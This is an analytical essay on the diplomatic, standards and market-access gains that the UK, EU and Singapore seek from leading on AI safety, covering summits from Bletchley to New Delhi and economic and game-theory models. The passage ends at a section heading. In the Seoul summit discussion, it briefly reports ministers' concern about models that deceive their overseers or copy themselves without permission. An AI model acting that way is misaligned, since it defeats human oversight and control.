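# What states gain from leading on AI safety: diplomatic influence, standards and market access

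## What does it mean for a state to lead on AI safety, and what could it gain?

AI safety means preventing artificial-intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Since about 2019, several governments have treated it as a matter of foreign policy as well as domestic protection, and some have hoped that moving early would give them a say over what others do. The clearest cases are the United Kingdom, Singapore and the European Union, which is not a state but is included here because it makes laws and trade policy as a bloc. A few companies in the United States and China do most of the advanced development (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*), so shaping the rules is one of the few ways anybody else can have influence.

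A state leads on AI safety when it invests early and visibly in making AI safe and seeks to have others follow. A government that quietly checks the software its hospitals buy is doing safety work, but it is not leading, because it isn't trying to get others to follow.

A state can lead on AI safety by bringing governments, companies and scientists together and steering what they discuss, or by writing binding rules. It can also test AI systems itself or give others the tools to do so. The UK hosted the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and tests AI systems through a state body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), but has put off a general AI law. The EU has relied mainly on regulation, above all its AI Act, and promotes its approach abroad through diplomacy and work in standards bodies. Singapore offers testing tools and a place to meet, and has so far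 preferred voluntary frameworks to a general AI law.

### Three gains, and a benefit that everybody shares

Agenda-setting is the power to decide which problems other governments discuss, and in what terms. Standards influence is the ability to get others to adopt one's preferred technical specifications or test methods. A technical standard is an agreed document on how to make a product, run a process or carry out a test. Following it is usually voluntary unless a law refers to it. Market access covers both how easily a state's firms can sell abroad and the terms the state can set for foreign firms that want to sell in its market.

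A state can have one of these without the others. It might host a summit that persuades twenty governments to worry about AI-designed pathogens, but leave engineers from other countries to choose the test. A state with a large market can set terms for foreign sellers without persuading any foreign government.

All three are private benefits, meaning they go to the state that acts, whereas safer AI also benefits other states. If testers in London find that a model will help somebody build a weapon, and the developer fixes it before release, people in Lagos and Lima are safer too, even though their governments paid nothing. This shared safety may well be the best reason to do the work, but it doesn't show whether the UK gained influence by doing it.

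Governments tend to present leadership on AI safety as both a benefit to the world and a national advantage. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak promised to make the new institute's work available to the world. He said this was morally right, and also economically right because a "global leader in safe AI" would attract jobs and investment. *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) describes AI as a technology "without a passport" and asks all countries to set protectionism aside. The same chapter describes how Singapore will use its testing tools to become a "global pace-setter".

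Some private benefits don't fit neatly under diplomatic influence, standards or market access. Cavanaugh and Singer argue that, besides prestige, AISI brings Britain early access to powerful models and an AI assurance industry (firms that test, audit and certify AI systems) of more than 12,500 people. Early access is closer to a security benefit, and the jobs are domestic employment rather than export sales, but both should be counted among Britain's gains.

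### What the three governments said they wanted

The EU set out its ambitions early, when the European Commission, its executive, endorsed voluntary guidelines for "trustworthy AI" on 8 April 2019. The guidelines, drafted by an expert group, contain seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

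In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the European Commission predicted that the EU's regulatory framework "will set the global standard for human-centric AI". It wanted to build a brand for ethical and secure products that would give European firms an edge over their rivals. It also thought the EU could lead in writing international guidelines and perhaps a way of assessing compliance with them. It planned to look for common ground first with like-minded countries such as Japan, Canada and Singapore, then widen the discussion, while working through the G7, the G20 and international standards bodies. A news report, *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019), described a European AI sector that had fallen behind China and the United States, and quoted Commission Vice-President Andrus Ansip on ethical AI as a possible "competitive advantage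 for Europe".

In its paper, the Commission credits Japan's G7 presidency with putting AI ethics high on the international agenda in 2016. By that account, Europe joined a discussion that another government had started, which weakens any later claim that Europe set the agenda.

The EU kept this ambition when it moved from guidelines to law. When the Commission proposed the AI Act, in *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), it said it wanted to turn Europe into the global hub for trustworthy AI. In a statement carried by data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, said that by setting the standards the EU could spread ethical technology worldwide and stay competitive. *Recital 8* of the final text, as published by the European Commission, lists being "a global leader" in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI as an objective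 that the Act supports.

Britain's case for leading on AI safety in 2023 rested more on its position than on any law. The UK government's press release *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called the country "well-placed to convene" because it ranked third in AI behind the United States and China and, having left the EU, could act faster. It also announced that Palantir, an American data company, would put its European AI headquarters in the UK, and noted the new London offices of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Including this business news in the summit announcement suggests that attracting investment was part of the summit's purpose.

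Five days later Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) previewed a speech in which Sunak would also pitch Britain as the intellectual home of AI regulation, and possibly the seat of a global regulator. In September the think tank Chatham House ran an article by O'Sullivan (2023), *AI Safety Summit*, whose headline raised the question of whether Britain could "write the AI rulebook". By late October Sunak had more concrete aims: a first international statement on the nature of the risks, a global expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and a national institute to test new models. He also said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Britain was betting that expertise and hosting could give it the kind of influence over AI regulation that the EU gets from its laws.

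Neither the June announcement nor the October speech lists technical standards among its goals. Three years on, they are near the centre. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wants to agree during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four guardrails:

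- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) adds that the target is the November 2027 leaders' summit, and that Burnham wants common international principles before any dedicated British AI law. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that Britain is being pitched as an "honest broker". In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks the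 UK can lead here but needs the United States and China on board, which is a demanding condition.

Singapore's stated aims were more modest. Action 15 of its 2023 strategy is to establish the country as an "ambitious and pragmatic international partner" on AI innovation and governance, to sustain its position as a trusted hub. The government hoped to "participate in shaping" international rules, whereas the Commission sought a global standard. Singapore's methods are also modest: bilateral projects with selected governments and companies, support for multilateral forums, and training for the 108 members of the Forum of Small States, which it convenes. The strategy has a commercial side too. Under Action 13, the government would help turn guidelines into technical standards and build up a domestic testing, inspection and certification industry.

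The Singapore government's (2026) update of the strategy is somewhat more ambitious. It now wants to support "standards leadership" and to become a regional hub for AI testing and assurance. It also argues that as the EU, the United States and others diverge on regulation, a host trusted by all sides becomes more valuable. Yang, in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*, also sees Singapore as a bridge between East and West, but notes that the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a 2025 expert meeting there, covers only technical safety research, not policy research. Experts from rival countries can presumably agree on a list of engineering problems more easily than on who should obey which rules.

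### Chronology, 2019 to December 2026

- 8 April 2019: The European Commission endorses the guidelines for trustworthy AI.
- 2019: Singapore issues its first national AI strategy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Strategy 2.0*.
- February 2020: The European Commission publishes a White Paper calling for an "ecosystem of trust" for AI.
- 21 April 2021: The Commission proposes the AI Act.
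- 2022: Singapore releases AI Verify, a toolkit for checking AI systems against governance principles, by the dating of the International Science Council (2026).
- 7 June 2023: The UK announces a global summit on AI safety.
- 26 October 2023: Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute.
- 1–2 November 2023: The UK hosts the Bletchley Park summit, and 28 governments sign its declaration.
- 4 December 2023: Singapore publishes its National AI Strategy 2.0.
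- 2024: South Korea hosts the second summit in the series.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act comes into force, as Plattform Lernende Systeme's *The European Union's AI strategy* records.
- Early 2025: France and India co-host the Paris AI Action Summit, and ORF Middle East notes that the US and the UK do not sign its declaration.
- 2025: The UK renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- May 2025: Experts who met in Singapore publish the Singapore Consensus.
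- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- 20 May 2026: Singapore updates its strategy.
- July 2026: Burnham becomes prime minister, breaks up the science department and moves AISI under a taskforce that reports to him, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: Burnham sets out the Manchester Compact.
- 4 December 2026: LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that leading AI companies have signed the Dumfries House Principles.

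### What counts as influence

A state has influence when others adopt what it wanted and would not otherwise have adopted it. Both halves need evidence.

The first half needs a record of what the state wanted beforehand, because without one almost any outcome could be called a success. Adoption also has to show up in conduct, such as a law, a budget line, a clause in a standard or a change to a product. For market access, the equivalent is a concession, such as a foreign regulator accepting a certificate it used to refuse or a foreign company changing what it sells to stay in the market.

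It is harder to show that a state's lead influenced other governments. A government that passes a similar law may have copied a third country, reacted to the same alarming news, or been heading that way already. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the leader's summit or statute, so the evidence is indirect: the order of events, borrowed wording, the adopter's own explanation, and what similar governments did with no leader to follow. Conclusions will therefore vary in confidence, and some cases will stay unresolved.

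Attendance at a summit doesn't meet this test, because governments go for many reasons, including to watch their rivals and to avoid being left out. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was at the Bletchley summit and thought it well worth holding. But in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he called it "more a conference than a summit" and found the declaration relatively thin on detail.

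A long list of signatures may show little about a state's leadership, because the easiest way to get many governments to sign a text is to ask nothing new of them. Refusals may be more informative, since a government that declines to sign presumably sees some disadvantage in signing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft all signed the Dumfries House Principles, but too recently for anyone to see whether they will behave differently. If they do, it will be hard to say how much credit the British government deserves, since King Charles III convened the first meeting and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the text.

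Praise is even weaker evidence, because it commits the speaker to nothing and often comes from people with a reason to please. The June 2023 press release quotes executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and Faculty, a British AI firm, nearly all of whom complimented the summit or Britain. All five companies had a presence in the UK. Singapore's update says that others have cited the Singapore Consensus internationally as a practical contribution, but this does not show that anyone changed a research budget because of it.

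This is a demanding test, and arguably too harsh on agenda-setting, because getting other governments into a room to discuss a subject is already part of the achievement. But a host can set the programme of its own meeting almost by definition. Agenda-setting is worth pursuing when it lasts, and governments keep working on the problem, in the same terms, at meetings called by others.

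## Why would leading on safety bring a state influence at all?

Safety work costs money, and other states benefit without paying, so a government needs another reason to go first. Economists and political scientists have proposed several, mostly from studies of military alliances, trade and product standards rather than AI. They disagree about how much a state can achieve without a large market, which matters a lot to Britain and Singapore.

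### Shared benefits with private ones attached

In economics, a public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it. States tend to supply too little of these goods because each would rather another state paid. *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 1984) examines spending that yields both a public and a private benefit, which economists call an impure public good.

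In their model, a buyer pays a price $p$ for each unit of some activity. Each unit yields $\beta$ units of private benefit and $\gamma$ units of benefit that everybody shares. The buyer keeps spending up to the point where

$$p = \beta\pi_x + \gamma\pi_z$$

Here $\pi_x$ is what the buyer would pay for one more unit of the private benefit, and $\pi_z$ is the same for the shared benefit. For an ordinary public good, $\beta$ is zero, so only the buyer's own gain from the shared benefit can justify the price.

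Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme of safety testing costs a state 8. It makes ten similar states safer, including the one that pays, and each values this at 3. Together they gain 30, but a state that counted only its own 3 would not pay. Now add a private gain of 6 from prestige, contracts or early knowledge of new models. The state's total gain is now 9, so it goes ahead, which it would not have done for either gain alone.

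Another state will follow only if its own testing programme would bring it more than the programme costs. If a second programme mostly repeats the first, it may add only 1 to the safety of the state that pays for it. With the same private gain of 6, that state would get a total benefit of 7 at a cost of 8, so it does better to rely on the first state's tests. But private gains can grow when other states are active. For instance, a test certificate is worth more when foreign laboratories use the same test. If that raises the second state's private gain to 7.5, its total benefit rises to 8.5, and it does better to run its own programme.

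Cornes and Sandler use NATO as an example. In the 1960s the alliance relied on nuclear deterrence, which protected every member, and the theory that allies would leave the spending to one another explained their behavior well. NATO later adopted a doctrine of "flexible response", which Cornes and Sandler date to 1973. European allies now had to be ready to fight a conventional war on their own soil, with forces that each could keep for its own purposes. Under the model, an ally would become less inclined to cut its budget when others raised theirs, and might even raise its own. Sandler and a colleague tested this prediction on nine allies and found strong support for it.

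The argument fails when a state can get the private gain without the safety work. Cornes and Sandler assume that the two come in fixed proportions, but politicians can often separate them. If a conference costing 2 would bring in 5 of those 6 units of private gain, the state gains a net 3 by hosting and only 1 by testing. Once it has hosted, testing would add 4 at a cost of 8, so a government that reasons this way will hold the conference and skip the tests.

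This explains why a state might lead if it gains from leading. But it assumes the 6 and doesn't explain why foreign governments or companies would give the leader anything.

### Strict rules in a large market

One answer is that companies will change what they do in order to keep selling in a large market. The law professor Anu Bradford gave the name "Brussels effect" to the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), and then in a shorter article, *Exporting Standards* (2014). In her account the EU doesn't need to persuade or threaten anyone. It needs five conditions, and she gives cases where each was missing:

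- **A large market.** An EU law on scrapping old cars had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe. Japanese and Korean makers, who sold many, adapted.
- **Regulatory capacity**, meaning the expertise to write rules and the power to punish firms that break them. Bradford thought that fast-growing Asian economies would take time to acquire it.
- **A preference for strict rules.** The EU had no common corporate tax rate to export, because Ireland, at 12.5%, and France, at about 34%, wanted different things.
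- **Targets that cannot move away.** Consumers mostly stay where they are, but capital doesn't, so a European tax on financial transactions might simply drive trading elsewhere.
- **Products or conduct that firms cannot easily divide by market.** Film distributors sold DVDs with regional codes, and employers can follow European labour law in Europe and laxer law at home.

The first four conditions lead a company to obey EU rules in Europe. Only the fifth leads it to follow them elsewhere, and that depends on the company's costs. Suppose a company makes 50 a year in the EU and complying there costs 20. It stays, because it still makes 30. It must then choose what to sell everywhere else. Selling the European version worldwide would cost it 7, in weaker features, slower releases and lost customers. Maintaining a second version would cost 12, in separate development, testing and support, so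 the company sells the European version everywhere. But if engineers can switch off the disputed feature by location for 2, the company will keep two versions and follow the EU rule only in the EU.

Software can be hard to divide in this way because some choices come early in development. A developer who wants two versions may have to split them near the start and then maintain both, which *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) calls "early forking". Siegmann and Anderljung thought both forms of the effect likely for parts of the AI Act.

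Sometimes the law prevents a company from following different rules in different markets. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the US authorities had cleared it. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the stricter regulator's decision applied worldwide.

These are all cases of the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies change their conduct but foreign law doesn't change. The de jure effect, in which other governments pass similar laws, can follow. Exporters that already pay to comply with EU rules have a reason to lobby for the same rules at home, so that their domestic rivals have to pay too.

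The usual precedent in digital policy is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025), companies such as Apple and Google adopted the GDPR's standards for their global markets, and the law inspired California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020. Crum adds that other countries were keen to meet the EU's standards so that data could keep flowing to and from Europe. Not every EU law gives other countries such a practical reason to copy it.

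Crum doubts that AI will follow the same path. Privacy law dealt with fairly well understood harms, whereas regulators are unsure what AI's main risks are or which rules would reduce them. The AI market may also be less concentrated than the market for internet platforms was. He expects something closer to "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different rules, watch one another's results and borrow what works. The EU would then have some influence, but would take as many ideas from abroad as it supplied.

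When two large markets disagree, Bradford expects the stricter one to prevail, whichever legislated first, and being early is not among her five conditions. Until the 1980s, the United States had the stricter consumer and environmental rules, and European firms adjusted to them. Then Europe tightened its rules and the roles reversed. If she is right, the EU's early start on AI law brings it little by itself, and its influence over companies depends on keeping the strictest rules and enforcing them.

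### Agreeing on one standard

States without a huge market might still get others to adopt their technical standards, because everybody gains from having a common one, though rarely equally. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, cite the political scientist Stephen Krasner's point that cooperation can leave every state better off and still favour some over others. For instance, a single design for electrical plugs would help trade, but countries that used a different design would have to replace their sockets.

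Game theorists treat this as a coordination problem. Suppose two countries are choosing between test methods A and B for AI systems. Country 1 already uses something like A, and country 2 uses something like B. The payoffs are again invented, and country 1's comes first in each cell.

| | Country 2 chooses A | Country 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 chooses A** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Country 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

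Two states that use different methods would both prefer to agree on one, but each wants the other to switch. Once they have settled on either method, neither gains by abandoning it on its own.

Moving first can decide the outcome. If country 1 builds laboratories for A, trains inspectors to use it and writes it into law, country 2 gets 2 if it also adopts A and 0 if it doesn't, so it adopts A. This works only if country 1 would find it hard to back out. If country 1 only publishes a test method that it could drop next year, it has committed to very little, and country 2 may wait.

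A large market can undo the advantage. Suppose that country 2 is big enough to get 3 from using B on its own, even when country 1 uses A. Country 2 then prefers B whatever country 1 does. Country 1 gets 0 if it stays with A and 2 if it switches to B, so it switches and wastes whatever it spent on laboratories for A.

The third influence is how well a country's own way of making standards fits the international one, which Büthe and Mattli call institutional complementarity. Most international product standards come from two private bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their committees settle the scope of a standard early and the details later, and don't go back to a settled point unless members reject the draft outright. A delegation that arrives early with one agreed position therefore has far more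 say than one that comments near the end.

European countries usually have a single national standards body, through which firms can communicate with the international committees. The United States has several hundred competing organisations that share news of international projects only with their paying members. US firms often hear about these projects late, and US delegates struggle to speak for the whole country.

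Büthe and Mattli surveyed 1,385 manufacturers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK in 2001 and 2002. Large majorities of both the American and the European firms expected standard-setting to keep moving to the international level. But 93% of the European firms thought standards should be made first and foremost at that level, against 52% of the American ones. American firms also found more often that the first draft of an international standard differed from what they were already doing. Firms in both places ranked involvement, and early involvement, well ahead of anything else that had helped them change a draft.

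The summary of Büthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* concludes that influence depends on timely information and a single voice, not on the economic power of states. The survey doesn't quite support this. Büthe and Mattli regard the United States and Europe as evenly matched in power, so the gap in influence between their firms needs another explanation. Comparing two equal powers can show that organisation matters, but not that good organisation would let a small state such as Singapore prevail over either. The respondents also made products such as steel, chemicals and medical devices, and they were judging their own success.

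Influence over international standards is still valuable. World Trade Organization rules require members to base technical regulations that affect market access on international standards wherever possible, so a voluntary standard can determine what a country's firms can sell abroad.

### The power of the chair

A government can also gain influence by chairing negotiations. *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) argues that large negotiations go wrong without someone in charge. Agendas fill up with too many items, and governments hide what they would accept and so miss deals that would suit them all. A group may also need someone to speak for it to outsiders. States therefore let one of their number, as chair, manage the agenda, broker agreements and represent the group.

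The chair has two advantages. Governments tell it in private how far they are willing to go, so it knows more than any other participant about which deals are possible. It also decides the order of business, who speaks, which draft everyone works from and how to summarise the result. Tallberg expects chairs to use these advantages for themselves as well as for the group, by steering talks towards the deal they like best among those the others would accept.

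A chair can steer talks only towards deals that the other participants would accept. If strictness were scored from 0 to 10 and every participant could accept anything between 4 and 7, a chair that wanted 6 could probably get it, but one that wanted 9 would have to settle for 7. If a newcomer then refused anything above 5 and the meeting worked by consensus, the chair would get 5. Majority voting would let the chair proceed without the newcomer's agreement.

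A chair's influence also depends on how it gets the job. Tallberg expects states to give a rotating chair plenty of latitude, because each will have its turn. When they elect a chair, they can pick a country with moderate or weak views and watch it closely. His evidence comes largely from the EU, where governments used the rotating presidency as a platform for influence (Tallberg 2009). The G20 chair also rotates, but G20 members decide by consensus, so Britain, as chair in 2027, should have more say over what they discuss than over what they promise.

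Hosts of one-off summits have more control than most chairs because they also choose the guests. But nobody has appointed them to rescue a deal that the participants badly want, and guests with little at stake can be content with a vague text.

Tallberg also sets out a rival view, in which chairs persuade because others see them as legitimate and impartial, and lose that standing if they push their own interests. This is awkward for any government that wants to be seen as impartial while pursuing its own gains, because it looks less neutral the more openly it talks about the jobs and investment that AI safety will bring home.

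Middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic or technical weight but without the resources of the United States or China, often specialise in a subject and convene other states to work on it. Foreign policy scholars use the term niche diplomacy for when a government concentrates on a subject where it has skills or credibility and larger states have left room. Canada did this with anti-personnel landmines, leading the process that produced the 1997 treaty banning them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. A niche is easiest to hold when the great powers have little interest in it, and they are now paying attention to AI.

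### Expertise

Governments may also follow a state because its people know more. Some sociologists go further and treat standard-setting as a search for the best technical answer, in which engineers from any country can agree and national power hardly matters. Büthe and Mattli reject this view because, if it were true, American and European firms should have been equally happy with the resulting standards.

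They do think that expertise is a condition of influence. ISO and IEC committees reach consensus when nobody sustains an objection on technical grounds, and members can overrule an objection that lacks a technical reason. A delegation that cannot explain what is wrong with a draft will therefore have trouble changing it. Tallberg makes a related point about chairs, who often know the subject unusually well because they can draw on the staff of a permanent secretariat. A state with a testing institute can draw on its staff in a similar way.

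But knowing which standard is best doesn't settle who should pay to adopt it. In 2004, American and European participants agreed on a common crash-test dummy for side impacts. Six years later, according to Büthe and Mattli, US and European regulators still required different dummies, so carmakers had to run two sets of tests.

Expertise also earns deference only while others lack it, and larger governments can hire their own scientists, often the same ones a smaller state relies on. In AI, much of what a testing institute knows comes from examining models that belong to private companies, most of them American. If those companies stop cooperating, or their government objects, a smaller state cannot easily make up for the lost access by spending more.

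### Do the great powers decide anyway?

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, thinks most of this reasoning gives smaller states too much credit. In *All Politics Is Global*, he argues that the states with the largest internal markets write the world's regulations. In 2007 he wrote in Cato Unbound, an online debating journal, that agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules, and that without it, attempts to coordinate will be incomplete. On this view, a middle power that moves early can propose rules, but they will not work globally unless the great powers agree to them.

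Some of the declarations that governments sign may be what Drezner calls "sham standards", rules so loose that they have no real effect. Such standards let everybody claim success without changing anything. The law professor Kal Raustiala highlighted the idea in a reply, Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007).

Drezner counted the EU as a great power alongside the United States, so his objection applies much more strongly to Britain and Singapore than to the EU. When the great powers disagree, he expects rival standards, whereas Bradford expects companies to adopt the stricter rule if they cannot make different versions of their products for different markets. Both treat market size as a main source of influence, and neither gives a mid-sized country much hope of imposing its rules on others.

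Another participant, Ann Florini, wrote in Cato Unbound (2007) that Drezner "badly overstates his case" but makes a useful point, which seems about right. His theory is better at explaining who can block a rule than which of several acceptable rules the great powers will choose. In the earlier example, the large country 2 gets 4 if both sides use its own method B and 3 if it goes alone. If it would get 3.9 from sharing method A, it would hardly fight over the difference, and a competent early proposal for A might well win. So a smaller state has its best chance where the great powers want some common rule and don't much care about the details. Methods for testing models may sometimes meet those conditions, but limits on what companies may build almost certainly don't.

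### What to expect of the UK, the EU and Singapore

| If this is the main mechanism | UK | EU | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private gains pay for safety work** | Keeps funding tests while they bring prestige and early access to models | Keeps strict rules while they don't put its own firms at a disadvantage | Prefers tools that also build up its testing industry |
| **Brussels effect** | Little, because the market is too small | Strong where companies cannot cheaply make two versions, weak elsewhere | Almost none |
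| **Coordination on standards** | Its methods spread if they arrive early and larger states have no firm preference | Does well in formal standards bodies | Gains more by making its tools fit other countries' rules than by competing with them |
| **Chairing and niche diplomacy** | Much say over topics, little over commitments | Less than from its laws | Modest agreements on subjects where rivals already overlap |
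| **Expertise** | Lasts as long as its testers know things that others don't | Helps in drafting and enforcing rules | Strongest among governments with few testers of their own |
| **Great powers decide** | Proposes | Decides jointly with the United States, or ends up with a rival standard | Proposes |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, which will make it hard to tell how much each contributes. The G20 text that Britain wants in 2027 is a fair test between Drezner and Tallberg. If Drezner is right that only the great powers matter, the text should be firm where the US, the EU and China already agree and vague everywhere else, and a different host would have got much the same result. If Tallberg is right that the chair matters too, British preferences should show within that area of agreement, in the choice of topics and the wording of the first draft.

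For the EU, the most informative cases are requirements that companies could confine to Europe at little cost. Bradford's theory implies that companies will do so, so those that apply such a requirement worldwide must have some other reason, perhaps that customers elsewhere want it too. Singapore's tools test whether usefulness can make up for size. If a foreign firm adopts them because its own regulator accepts the results, that is mostly evidence about the regulator. Adoption without that incentive would be better evidence that Singapore had persuaded others.

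## Did the Bletchley summit let the UK set the world's agenda?

The summit let the UK set the agenda for about a year, within the series of summits it had started. In November 2023 the UK got 27 other countries to discuss a subject it had chosen, the dangers of the most advanced AI. By February 2025 France had replaced that subject with its own. Most of what has lasted is outside the summit declarations, namely a scientific report and AI companies' practice of publishing how they will deal with dangerous models.

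### What Britain got at Bletchley Park

The UK government published five objectives two months before the summit. According to its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), it wanted a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and an international process for dealing with them. It also wanted to discuss what companies should do, find subjects for joint research and new standards, and show that safe AI could do good. The emphasis on frontier AI was contentious because some participants thought that disinformation, bias and inequality were just as urgent.

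Britain largely got the declaration it wanted. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They singled out the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the problem of keeping AI systems in line with what people intend. The United States and China both signed, as did India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. But the signatories promised little beyond studying the risks together, developing policies that "may differ" from country to country, and meeting again in 2024.

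In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a smaller group went further and backed a plan for governments to help test new models before release. Ten countries, the EU and some leading developers took part, but China did not.

Sunak had wanted a global expert panel but got a single report on the state of the science. Britain's science department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead it, with advisers from the participating countries. This was much less than a permanent international body, but work could start at once.

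Participants put off the stricter ideas, such as treating powerful models as dangerous until their developers had proved them safe, or letting governments test models during training.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Name** | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
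| **Main themes** | Frontier risks | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Access, innovation, jobs, sustainability | Access, growth, skills |
| **Severe risks from frontier AI** | Central | In more detail | Absent | Absent |
| **Scientific report** | Commissioned | Interim edition noted | Absent | Absent |
| **Company safety commitments** | Seven companies publish policies | 16 companies promise frameworks | One brief mention | Only "industry-led voluntary measures" |
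| **UK and US** | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| **China** | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |

The British agenda reached its high point in the outcome documents of the Seoul summit, which the UK chaired with South Korea. Leaders of ten countries and the EU put innovation and inclusivity beside safety, but the ministers' statement, signed by 27 countries and the EU, was more specific about danger than anything agreed at Bletchley. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three Seoul texts. In their statement, ministers described models that could help people acquire chemical or biological weapons, deceive their overseers or copy themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies on thresholds for severe risk and to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. They also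 noted the interim edition of Bengio's report. China signed none of the Seoul texts, so the agenda had lost the support of one of the two governments that mattered most to it.

Britain had co-chaired the Seoul summit, so Paris was the first one run by other countries, and most of Britain's agenda was dropped there. In the final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. They did not mention frontier AI, the thresholds promised in Seoul or Bengio's finished report. Their priorities were wider access to AI, innovation, jobs and sustainability.

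Safety also had little place at the Paris venue itself. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the report was discussed in a back room and company safety frameworks were presented in hotels around the city. He sympathised with Bletchley's aims and was plainly disappointed, which may have coloured his account, but the final statement supports it.

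The British agenda almost disappeared at the New Delhi summit. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has the support of 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Its seven themes include skills, energy efficiency and access to computing. On safety, signatories agreed that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects", and recognised the importance of voluntary measures led by industry. The text does not mention Bletchley. Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

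The summit series continues without its original focus on safety. Switzerland will host the next meeting in 2027, and according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026), officials chose the name "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity and neutrality. Britain therefore started a lasting institution but set its purpose only briefly, which is roughly what one would expect when each host controls its own programme.

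The scientific report, now called the International AI Safety Report, has done better. It appeared in full in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026. It is the most durable thing Britain got at Bletchley, although the declarations from two successive summits did not mention it. It may also have to compete for attention with a separate scientific panel under the United Nations, to which the Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment. The UN had set up its own expert advisory body on AI before Bletchley, so Britain can take credit for Bengio's report but not for the general idea that governments need scientific advice on AI.

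### Why Britain did not sign in Paris

Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that China signed the declaration, but the UK and the US did not. France and India co-hosted the summit. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and he attacked burdensome regulation.

Britain's position was less clear. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the statement but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the "harder questions around national security". Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that the refusal had anything to do with American objections to the wording (*AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’*,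 The Independent, 2025).

The Law Gazette concluded that the UK refused to sign because the statement was too vague, and the US because it disliked regulation. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to tell what the UK government disagreed with. The fact-checking charity Full Fact titled its response *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

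Britain said it refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 because the text was too vague on governance and national security. That explanation is plausible, since the statement left out most of what Britain had wanted at Bletchley. It looks weaker after New Delhi in 2026, where Britain endorsed a declaration that is no firmer on either subject.

The change was that the United States signed too. Britain and the US have made the same choice about the main declaration at all four summits, under different parties in both countries. Four cases are too few to show that London follows Washington, and close allies often agree, but officials in Beijing may still notice the pattern.

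### How company safety frameworks became law

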